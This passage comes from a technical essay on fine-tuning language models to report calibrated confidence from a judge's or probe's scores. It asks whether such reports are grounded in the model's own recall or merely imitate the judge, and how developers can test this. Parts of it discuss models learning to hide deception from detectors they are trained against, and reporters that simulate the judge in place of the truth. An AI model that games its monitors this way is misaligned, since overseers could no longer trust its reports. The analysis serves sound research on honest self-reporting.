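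In a later note, Byrnes concedes that if a way to avoid the detector already exists by chance, reward can still reinforce it. He also points out that language models have no such separation between beliefs and desires. Training only the report, with separate weights and a probe that reads the unchanged model, would imitate part of that separation. The reward could then change what the model states about an answer but not the hidden states the probe uses to judge it.

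Some interpretability researchers argue more broadly that it is acceptable to train on a probe as long as other, sufficiently different measures stay out of training. All training optimizes an imperfect measure, and models can exploit human ratings and automatic graders as well as probes, so these researchers consider whether probes are more fragile a question for experiments. Because training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward, the intended behavior only has to be easier to learn than fooling the probe. Prasad and colleagues interpret their own result this way.

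*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against deception detectors has sometimes produced honest models and sometimes models that hide their deception. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about which outcome to expect.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the developer has other evidence that training hasn't affected. Developers often have such evidence when the judge assesses correctness, because a person can look up when the Suez Canal opened regardless of how the model's hidden states have changed. The objection is much stronger for answers that nobody can check, which are also the answers for which developers most need a judge. In those cases, the developer has even more reason to prefer a single round of fine-tuning and should keep at least one different kind of judge out of training.

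## What separates a grounded report from an imitation of the judge

When a person says "I'm 40% sure", listeners take it to describe how well that person remembers. A model trained on a judge's scores can state the same well-calibrated figure even if its memory of the answer had no effect on which figure it stated. Whether the figure depends on the model's memory matters most when the judge is wrong or the model changes.

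### Three models that state 40%

Suppose a developer trains three models on the same judge's scores. Each answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and states 40% confidence, but for a different reason.

- The recall model retrieves the date weakly, with some support for 1859 and some for 1869. This weak retrieval causes the 40%.
- The topic model detects that the question asks for the opening date of an engineering project. It gets about 40% of such questions right, and its figure depends only on the kind of question.
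- The style model has learned which wordings the judge scores highly. It has written a bare date with no supporting detail, and the judge usually gives such answers about 0.4.

Only the recall model gives a grounded report of how well it remembers the date. The topic and style models only imitate the judge.

The training loss is the same for all three on this answer, because it depends only on the stated confidence q and the judge's score J. If the loss is (q − J)² and J is 0.4, all three have a loss of 0. Rare disagreements with the judge on other answers add little to the loss. If the topic model matches the judge on 98% of the training examples and is off by 0.5 on the rest, its average loss is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005.

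The models part when something changes one of the causes and leaves the others alone. The table gives figures that each might then state.

| Situation | Recall model | Topic model | Style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Suez question | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The model has since learned the canal's history and answers "1869" | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| The question is about the Panama Canal, whose date the model recalls well | 90% | 40% | 40% |
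| The model gives the wrong Suez date but adds confident detail | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The training data may include questions like the Panama one. If the judge gives that answer 0.9, stating 40% gives the topic and style models a loss of 0.25. But a single round of fine-tuning contains no examples of a model that has since learned the answer.

### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these reports would count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the least demanding definition. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They illustrate this using two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, then described its creative process and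 claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating human accounts of writing. In the other, Gemini inferred from the predictability of its own text that its temperature setting was low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a causal link between a state and a report of it is not enough for introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind the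 report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also found that models' estimates of their own sampling temperature followed the style of the text. Four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting.

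Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed.
- Internality: the state's influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that works out its state by rereading what it wrote doesn't qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its state before reporting it.

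The last condition excludes cases in which a state directly affects what the model says without the model registering that state. If researchers stimulate a model's representation of love, the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own thoughts. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

To apply these definitions, "40% sure" has to describe some internal state, taken here to be the strength of the model's recall.

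| Requirement | Recall model | Topic model | Style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a causal link from the state | Met | Not met | Met if weak recall caused the bare wording |
| More reliable than an equally cheap outside process | Depends on what the outsider can read | Probably not met, since an outsider can learn which topics it gets wrong | Not met |
| Lindsey's four conditions | First three met, fourth unknown | Fails grounding | Fails internality |

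The style model can meet the least demanding definition. If it tends to write bare dates when its recall is weak, weak recall affects the wording, which in turn affects the figure, as in the temperature example. The recall model can fail the test of privileged access. A linear probe that reads the same hidden state needs only a few thousand multiplications, so a developer with access to the model's internals might do as well as the model's own report, although a user who sees only text could not.

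A developer needs grounding to get confidence figures that stay accurate as the model learns, and privileged access to get information the judge lacks. A report can be accurate without either. Lindsey points out that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, just because it was trained to.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on Lindsey's fourth condition. The researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's hidden state at one of ten word positions, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". In three open models, some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, affected whether the model reported a change, and others affected which position it named. Restoring the first group's normal outputs suppressed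 reports even when the second group still carried the location. This fits a separate detection step, although critics argue that such results may show only a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The experiment did not involve confidence.

### The direct translator and the judge simulator

The worry that training might produce an imitator is older than this method. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they know the right answer.

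Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. They give the same answers whenever the video reveals the truth. But suppose a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The predictor's state still has to reflect the tampering, because that determines what the camera will show. The direct translator therefore reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

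In confidence training, the judge takes the person's place and the model's recall takes the place of the predictor's state. A direct translator turns the strength of recall into a percentage, while a judge simulator predicts the score the judge would give. The topic and style models are both crude judge simulators.

The argument is stronger for a judge than for a careful person. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes, and note that any mistake would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. A judge's scores contain errors throughout. In the earlier canal example, the judge scored answers at 0.67 although only 20% were right. A direct translator that reported 20% would have a loss of (0.20 − 0.67)² = 0.22 on each of these answers, while a perfect judge simulator would have a loss of zero.

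Training might not replace the translator with a simulator. The model might instead learn to raise its confidence on canal questions and otherwise keep reporting its recall. Real models probably combine several such mechanisms, so their reports may be grounded on some topics and imitate the judge on others.

### When simulating the judge is harder to learn

If a direct translator and a human simulator fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done and needs only to match the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing reporters for complexity or computation time. But they objected that the translator's penalty would grow with the complexity of the predictor, while the simulator's would depend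 mainly on the human. With a complex enough predictor, the simulator could be penalized less.

A judge can be much easier to simulate than a person. If the judge is a linear probe, a model that already has the relevant hidden state only needs to compute one weighted sum. Exactly simulating a large language model that reads the whole answer would take a lot of computation, but a rough simulation may be enough. Seo and colleagues' question-only judge performed fairly close to a probe, so a model could match much of a judge's ranking by learning which topics score badly.

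The judge is hardest to imitate when it looks up each answer. The model can't repeat the search, so its best prediction of the verdict has to draw on what it knows about the answer. The topic would still help, but would leave much of the variation in verdicts unexplained. A developer can make imitation harder by including many questions on the same topic that differ in how well the model knows them, and several answers to each question in the same style. Averaging the probe's scores over all answers to a question, as Xi and colleagues did in one variant, makes imitation easier, because "1859" and "1869" then get the same target when they answer the same question.

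Xi and colleagues also tested why their probe's scores were better training targets than measured accuracy, the share of sampled answers that were right. They trained one copy of the model on hybrid targets, which kept the probe's ranking of the examples but took their values from measured accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the hybrid gave an ECE of 0.145, compared with 0.228 for measured accuracy and 0.113 for the probe's own scores. The copies trained on the probe's ranking also fitted their targets more closely. This supports their view that a model learns most easily what its hidden states already encode. Those states encode the topic of a question as well as whether the model recalls the answer.

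Christiano and colleagues also proposed favoring reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's work. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator needs the finished video. The equivalent here would be to ask for the confidence figure before the answer, when the style model has no wording to read. This would not affect the topic model, and it might not stop the style model either, since a model can often predict how it will word an answer. Christiano and colleagues found the same weakness in their version, because a reporter can sometimes predict what a person will believe before working out what is true.

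Rewarding reports for being sensitive to the model's state can still produce ungrounded reports. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose arbitrarily among answers a person would find plausible. A confidence figure could likewise change with irrelevant details of the hidden state. To count as grounded, the figure has to rise when recall gets stronger and fall when it gets weaker.

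### What a copy of a probe reports

A grounded report is hard to tell from an imitation when the judge is a probe, because a probe reads the model's own hidden states. A model that learns to state the probe's score seems to be reporting on itself, even though it is also copying the judge.

But if the probe gives the Suez answer 0.4 because it detects a question about opening dates, a faithful copy of the probe behaves like the topic model. Its figure depends on something inside the model, but not on how well the model remembers the date.

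The copy also doesn't have to read the same state as the probe. Xi and colleagues' probe read the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, but they trained the base version of that model, which has different weights. The states the probe read can't directly cause the trained model's figures. At best, the trained model uses similar states of its own.

The trained model's figures followed the probe's closely. In the quarter of answers on which the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's score, the trained model's figures differed from the probe's by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a copy trained on the original model's own stated confidence. A model trained on a different signal, the frequency of each answer, inherited that signal's mistakes. These results show that models learn the judgments they are trained on, whether or not they use recall to do so.

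The state that the probe reads may also play no part in producing the answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, it had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence. The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the model's answers:

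- Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states as the model reasoned changed the accuracy of two models by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the strength.
- Choosing the best-scoring of 12 solutions gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, against 75% for taking the most common answer.
- Blending in hidden states from correct solutions reduced its accuracy from 65% to 0% at one strength.

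Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but their evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. Blending the hidden states of two solutions may break the computation whether or not the probe's direction has a causal effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting that direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the model sometimes solved. But the published percentages are consistent with a set of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more right answers.

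Even if the conclusion is right, a report of the signal could still be grounded, because grounding requires the report, not the answer, to depend on the state. But a signal that merely accompanies errors is less reliable, because training or a new kind of question can break the association. The report would then still follow the signal, but the signal would no longer indicate whether the answer was right.

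### Evidence for an internal confidence signal

A grounded report is possible only if the model has a relevant state to report. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a state in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its own answer, then asked for its confidence. The model might work out its confidence when it reads the request, or it might retrieve an estimate it had already formed.

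The evidence favors retrieval. The team added a direction associated with high or low confidence to the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, before the prompt mentions confidence. This raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. Swapping hidden states at this position between questions also shifted the stated confidence. For example, a state from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence the model stated for another answer, although the prompt's wording stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect.

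The team also blocked the position that produces the rating from reading certain earlier positions. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings, while blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no clear effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the words in between. The team considers retrieval the main route, but not the only one.

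This retrieved state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words, so it isn't just a measure of those probabilities. Changing the hidden state from which the model begins its answer had no effect on confidence, so the model seems to evaluate the answer after writing it instead of reporting on the process that produced it. That evaluation could draw on topic or wording as well as recall. The team could also predict correctness from positions where changing the hidden state had no effect on confidence, so a successful probe may read information that doesn't affect the report.

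These findings may not extend to other self-reports. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking models to rate their own emotions changes the state that the rating is supposed to describe.

Models also appear to use an internal confidence signal when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's first-round confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the options, predicted later abstention far better than question difficulty did. The confidence that models stated separately also helped predict abstention, but it was worse than the calculated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

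The team then changed Gemma 3 27B's hidden states along a confidence direction. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The team built the direction from differences in how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so adding it may have partly pushed the model directly towards answering.

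### Confident errors that look like recall

A state that influences both reports and decisions may still be a poor guide to the truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. The same association gives the right answer when the model is asked where he studied.

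They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model answers. They classed an error as associated, like the Chicago example, if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

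| Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Errors the model refused to make after training to refuse that kind | 33% | 82% |

Some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers comes from the classification itself, which selects errors that depend strongly on the subject. But Cheang and colleagues found the same similarity in measurements they had not used for the classification. An AUROC of 0.69 means some usable signal remains. Associated errors were more common for famous subjects, making up about three in ten errors for the most popular group, so they may matter more to ordinary users than the totals suggest.

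The wrong Suez date may be an error of this kind, since 1859 is closely linked to the canal. A real model could recall it strongly, and a grounded report would then be about 90%. The topic model's 40% would be ungrounded but much closer to the truth. This is compatible with the evidence for an internal confidence signal, because a model can hold and use a signal that measures the strength of an association.

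Training on a probe does not remove the problem. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues found questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average score for these answers was 0.67, and the trained models' confidence figures were also high.

### Whether the source of a calibrated figure matters

An imitation is good enough for many purposes. A calibrated figure helps a user decide which answers to check, whether it comes from recall or from a record of which topics the model gets wrong. Song and colleagues argue that a report without privileged access is no different in practice from an outside evaluator. Such a report is still useful, because users who can't see hidden states or run a second system can get the evaluator's estimates from the model itself.

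A report that imitates the judge fails where the judge fails. Its confidence in answers about canals stays at 67% even after the model has learned the right dates. A grounded report could catch some of the judge's mistakes, but only if the model's recall and the judge are wrong on different answers.

If familiar dates mislead both the judge and the model's recall, a grounded report may catch none of those mistakes. Cheang and colleagues found that the errors hardest to detect from a model's hidden states are those based on strong associations, so this overlap is a real possibility.

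## Testing whether the reports are grounded

The recall, topic and style models of the previous section all output 40% for the Suez answer, and ordinary measures of calibration can't distinguish them. A developer has to find or create cases in which their figures would differ. Some already exist because the judge makes mistakes, and finding them takes only some extra grading. Training another model for comparison takes more work. Changing the model's knowledge or computation takes the most work and requires access to its weights.

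### Checking the answers the judge got wrong

Suppose an independent grader marks 1,000 new answers and finds that the judge was wrong about 150 of them, scoring a wrong answer above 50% or a right one below it. The developer counts how often the trained model's stated confidence on those 150 is on the same side of 50% as the judge's score. If the model's reports copy the judge, the two will match on nearly all of them.

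A report needs more than some disagreement with the judge to pass, because a careless copy of the judge also disagrees sometimes. The table compares three invented reports. The careless copy falls on the opposite side of 50% from the judge one time in ten, at random. The informed report is based on information that the judge lacks, so it disagrees mostly where the judge is wrong.

| Report | Agrees with the judge when the judge is right (of 850) | Agrees with the judge when the judge is wrong (of 150) | Correct side of 50% (of 1,000) |
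|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 850 | 150 | 850 |
| Careless copy | 765 | 135 | 780 |
| Informed report | 808 | 90 | 868 |

The careless copy disagrees with the judge at the same rate whether the judge is right or wrong. The informed report disagrees with 5% of the judge's correct verdicts and 40% of its mistakes. With 150 mistakes, the standard error of that 40% is four percentage points, so this many answers is enough to detect a large difference.

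A judge's mistakes tend to have scores near 0.5, where a small random error can move the report to the other side of 0.5. The developer should therefore compare answers with similar scores. Among answers that the judge scored between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, an informed report would be lower on average for the wrong answers than for the right ones. A report that copied the judge's score would have almost the same average for both groups.

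A pass shows that the report contains information missing from the judge's score. That information need not come from recall, because fine-tuning can average out a probe's random errors, and a model can learn more accurately than the judge which topics it gets wrong. Running the same count on the model's confidence from before training also helps. If the original model disagreed with 60 of the judge's mistakes and the trained model disagrees with only five, training has removed useful information.

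### Why agreement with a mistaken judge doesn't prove imitation

The model's own state, such as a strong link between the Suez Canal and 1859, may make both the judge's score and a grounded report too high, even though neither was copied from the other.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found this kind of error in models that had no judge to imitate. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The targets came from an answer key, and the prediction came from a linear readout of the hidden state instead of a figure in words. They then compared the predictions with the models' accuracy and with their output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong:

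consistency = 1 − H / ln M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is largest when the options are equally likely. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

On medical questions about topics left out of training, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, even though accuracy was close to zero on many questions because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test topics were closer to the training topics than the medical ones were.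 More generally, Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so on other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data.

A model trained this way would share many of a judge's mistakes on unfamiliar topics even if it had never seen any of the judge's scores. To partly separate imitation of the judge from misplaced certainty, the developer can ask the model each of the 150 misjudged questions ten more times. If the model answers "1859" every time, either explanation could account for a high report. If it answers "1859" four times and gives several other dates, it has little reason for confidence, so a report of 80% that matches the judge's 0.8 is better evidence of imitation. The developer can also test right answers that the judge underrates. If the model gives the same right answer all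 ten times but reports 30%, as the judge does, the report follows the judge's score rather than the model's own consistency.

This refinement requires ten extra answers per question and no extra training. It still can't rule out that the model has learned to predict from a question's topic how consistent its answers will be.

### Training a second model on the same scores

The developer can train a second model on the same judge's scores to find out how much of the report someone could work out from the text. The second model sees the same questions and the first model's answers, but not the first model's hidden states. The developer then compares both models' figures with a grader's marks on new questions. If the second model is as accurate as the first, the test hasn't shown that the first model's reports are any better than an outside reader's. If the first model is more accurate, it may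 be using information about itself.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran a close variant of this test, training models on graded results instead of a judge's scores. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict whether it, and whether the other model, would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Given only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether its own answer would be right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama's answer would be right 78.2% of the time.

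Always predicting "right" would have scored about as high as either of those percentages, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. The AUROCs are more informative because they measure how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Predictor | Llama's success, from the question | Qwen's success, from the question | Llama's success, with the answer | Qwen's success, with the answer |
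|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Each model predicted both its own success and the other's, so averaging across the two models cancels out differences in their general skill at prediction. From the question alone, the models predicted their own success with an average AUROC of 0.755 and each other's with an average of 0.743. With the answer included, the averages were 0.813 and 0.830. Self-prediction was better by about 0.01 in the first setting and worse by about 0.02 in the second. With roughly 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so neither difference is good evidence of privileged access.

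The last two columns also show how a second model can do better for a reason unrelated to whether the reports are grounded. Qwen answered more questions correctly than Llama, so it could partly grade Llama's answers when given them. A strong second model could therefore outperform even a perfectly grounded report. The developer should use a model of similar ability, run the comparison in both directions and repeat it with the answers hidden.

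Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded records of eight models. It predicted the success of Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. The general predictor also predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 versus 0.835). This shows that training on other models' records can more than make up for any advantage a model has in predicting itself. It doesn't show that a model's own record is worthless, because the general predictor had eight times as many training examples in total.

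This skill transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, the general predictor ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. The second model can therefore perform well on questions familiar to the developer and still be poorly calibrated on new ones.

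### How agreement between models hides private knowledge

If a second model predicts a model's success as well as the model itself does, that doesn't prove the first model has no private information about its own success. Suppose both models are right on 60% of questions, both are wrong on 20%, and only one is right on the remaining 20%. If the second model knew exactly which questions it would get right, it could predict the first model's results with 80% accuracy by assuming they matched its own, using only knowledge of itself.

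Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this happens in practice. They gave questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's hidden states before it answered. They trained probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly, using either the target's own hidden states or another model's. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

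Across all the questions, probes on the target's own states had no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where either the target or the other model was correct, but not both. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could have learned to predict the target's correctness by reversing the other model's signal.

On factual questions, the target's own states now had a modest advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, but this is a share of the possible improvement, not a gain of five percentage points:

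share of the gap closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

For example, if the other model's AUROC is 0.50 and the target's own is 0.525, the advantage is 0.025/0.50, or 5%. Repeating the comparison with the larger Qwen-3-32B added gave advantages of between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models. Working back from the published percentages gives AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the probes on the targets' own states on these questions. The states held some private information, but the probes were still poor predictors.

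On mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage even where the models differed. The researchers suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can recognize, while success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has stored. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network.

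These results limit what Xiao and colleagues can conclude, because they compared predictors on the full set of questions. If agreement is similar on MMLU, most of their test questions could not show whether a predictor knew about one model or the other, and they could have missed a small private signal on the rest. Their practical conclusion still holds for an ordinary mix of questions, because a developer who only wants accurate predictions can get them from another model.

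The comparison on disagreements also exaggerates how useful the private signal is. On those questions, any information in the other model's states about its own success predicts the wrong result for the target, which could produce part of the gap. The gap is still evidence that models hold information about their own success, because this effect exists only if the other model's states contain such information. All of these results come from probes, so they don't show that a model's stated confidence uses this information.

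The developer can apply the same method to trained reports by comparing the first and second models only on questions where one is right and the other is wrong. About 200 of 1,000 factual questions would qualify. An AUROC of 0.55 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the advantages found here, so the test may need thousands of such questions. An advantage on these questions would suggest that private information reaches the report. Finding no advantage in mathematics would be only weak evidence that the report fails to use private information, since there may be none to use.

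### Changing the hidden state directly

Comparisons between models can show that a report contains private information, but not what caused the report. A grounded report needs two causal links, one from the strength of the model's recall to some internal signal, and one from that signal to the stated figure. Researchers can test the second link with activation patching, in which they copy hidden states from one run of the model into a second run and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

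*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, the study of probe-targeted fine-tuning, patched the position at which the model states its confidence. Patching was 91% effective in the forward direction and 89% in reverse, and it left 83% of answers unchanged. Control patches in the middle of the question did no better than chance. The effect grew stronger in later layers almost without exception (rank correlation 0.976).

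The study interprets poor stated confidence as a routing problem, in which the model has the relevant information but doesn't pass it on to the confidence it states. The patching results fit this interpretation, but they don't show what the information is about. If a model said 40% based only on the question's topic, copying the hidden state from the position where it states its confidence would carry over that 40% too. The study also did not trace the effect to particular components.

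Copying the hidden state at the final position is also almost guaranteed to succeed in late layers, because the model converts the last layer's hidden state there directly into words, so copying it copies the output. Kumaran and colleagues make this point about their own experiment on Gemma 3 27B. They replaced the words of the model's answer with an average signal, which removed the model's means of judging the answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the final position in late layers brought the confidence back almost completely. Restoring the hidden state at the line break just after the answer brought back only part of the confidence, and worked best at layer 25, earlier than the layers where restoring the final position worked. This partial recovery is more informative, because the model has to carry the signal from the line break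 to a later position before it can affect the report.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, combines interventions with a change of task. It compared Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with the spread of its probabilities over the answer options in a separate run. The two were related before fine-tuning and more closely related afterwards. In another task, the Delegate Game, the model chose whether to answer a question or defer. Training on this choice alone also improved its stated confidence, which suggests that decisions and reports draw on a common signal.

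Shifting Llama's hidden states along relevant directions changed its confidence reports but had little effect on the accuracy of its answers. This is good evidence for the second link, because the directions affected the reports. It provides little evidence about the first link, because reported confidence changed without a matching change in what the model knew. Some of the new reports must therefore have been less accurate than the old ones. Miao and Ungar could likewise raise or lower stated confidence using a direction nearly unrelated to the one that predicted accuracy.

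A different form of report can help exclude surface cues. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a version of the Delegate Game designed to discourage models from judging a question by how hard it looks. After the analysis controlled for surface cues, the models' decisions to answer or delegate were, in most cases, more closely related to the spread of their answer probabilities than their stated confidence was. A developer could therefore check whether a trained model delegates the same questions for which it states low confidence. If it does, its reports are less likely to be a habit tied to one prompt, although a model that judges questions by topic could also pass this check.

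A patch can test both links only if the hidden states it swaps come from runs that differ in what the model recalls. The developer could teach one of two copies of the model the Suez date, then ask both the same question. Copying the hidden states at the words "Suez Canal" from the informed copy into the other should raise the reported figure if the report is grounded. If the report depends only on the topic, the figure should stay at 40%, since both copies' hidden states represent a question about a canal. As a control, the developer could copy states from a third copy that has had the same amount of training on something else.

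Controls matter here because a report can change for reasons unrelated to the intended state. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. Without telling them, they took the score from a probe on the models' hidden states that measured, for instance, how positive the sentence was. Because the text was fixed, the models could not raise the score by writing something more cheerful. The probe's output rose over the turns, and the models described the sentence as positive more often. But both also rose when the score rewarded negativity and when it was random. Without those two conditions, the rise could have been mistaken for deliberate control. Across all their tests, Aoki and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects.

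### Teaching the model new facts

A developer can test whether the reports are grounded by teaching the model new facts, without further training the judge or the self-reports, and checking whether the model's reported confidence changes on the questions those facts answer. This check covers the whole chain from recall to report without requiring anyone to find the signal inside the model that connects the two.

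Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ran an experiment of this kind with a method called ESMA, which has no judge. The model answers a question in one conversation and, in another, says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns two points for a right answer with "yes", one for a right answer with "no", one for a wrong answer with "no" and none for a wrong answer with "yes". Training makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one and moves the weights towards the copies that score higher.

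They measured the result with a statistic called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" on questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" on questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. A model whose "yes" answers carry no information has a d′ of 0, however often it says "yes".

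On ordinary trivia, ESMA raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen2.5-3B. The models also improved in a format not used in training, in which they could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3B model's choice between the two matched whether its answer was right in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%. The training therefore taught more than a response to one prompt, but a model could also have improved in both formats by learning which topics it is weak on.

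To exclude familiar topics, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to half of the questions, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then applied ESMA using only trivia questions, and d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the training connected the model's reports to its new knowledge.

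Their other figures make this result much weaker. The share of fictional questions on which the model's "yes" or "no" was correct fell from 53.9% to 48.97% after ESMA. By then the model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, so always saying "no" would have been correct on 48.91%, almost the same share. If all the figures describe the same answers, the model said "yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. For example, saying "yes" to 0.13% of the questions it got right and 0.013% of those it got wrong would produce both the 48.97% and a d′ of about 0.65. The improvement may therefore depend on a few answers. Computing an AUROC from the probability of "yes", as the team did for trivia, would be a much better test.

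The model learned the fictional facts before it learned to report, so the experiment tested whether report training on trivia carried over to other facts the model already knew. It did not test whether reports change to reflect facts learned afterwards, such as whether a model that reports 40% for the Suez date would update that figure after learning the canal's history.

A developer could test that case directly by teaching the model several kinds of material after training its reports. The table shows how the confidence figure should change for the recall and topic models and for a model whose figure depends on how familiar the subject is.

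| What the model learns | Recall model | Topic model | Familiarity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right date for the Suez Canal | Rises | No change | Rises |
| A wrong date, taught just as thoroughly | Rises | No change | Rises |
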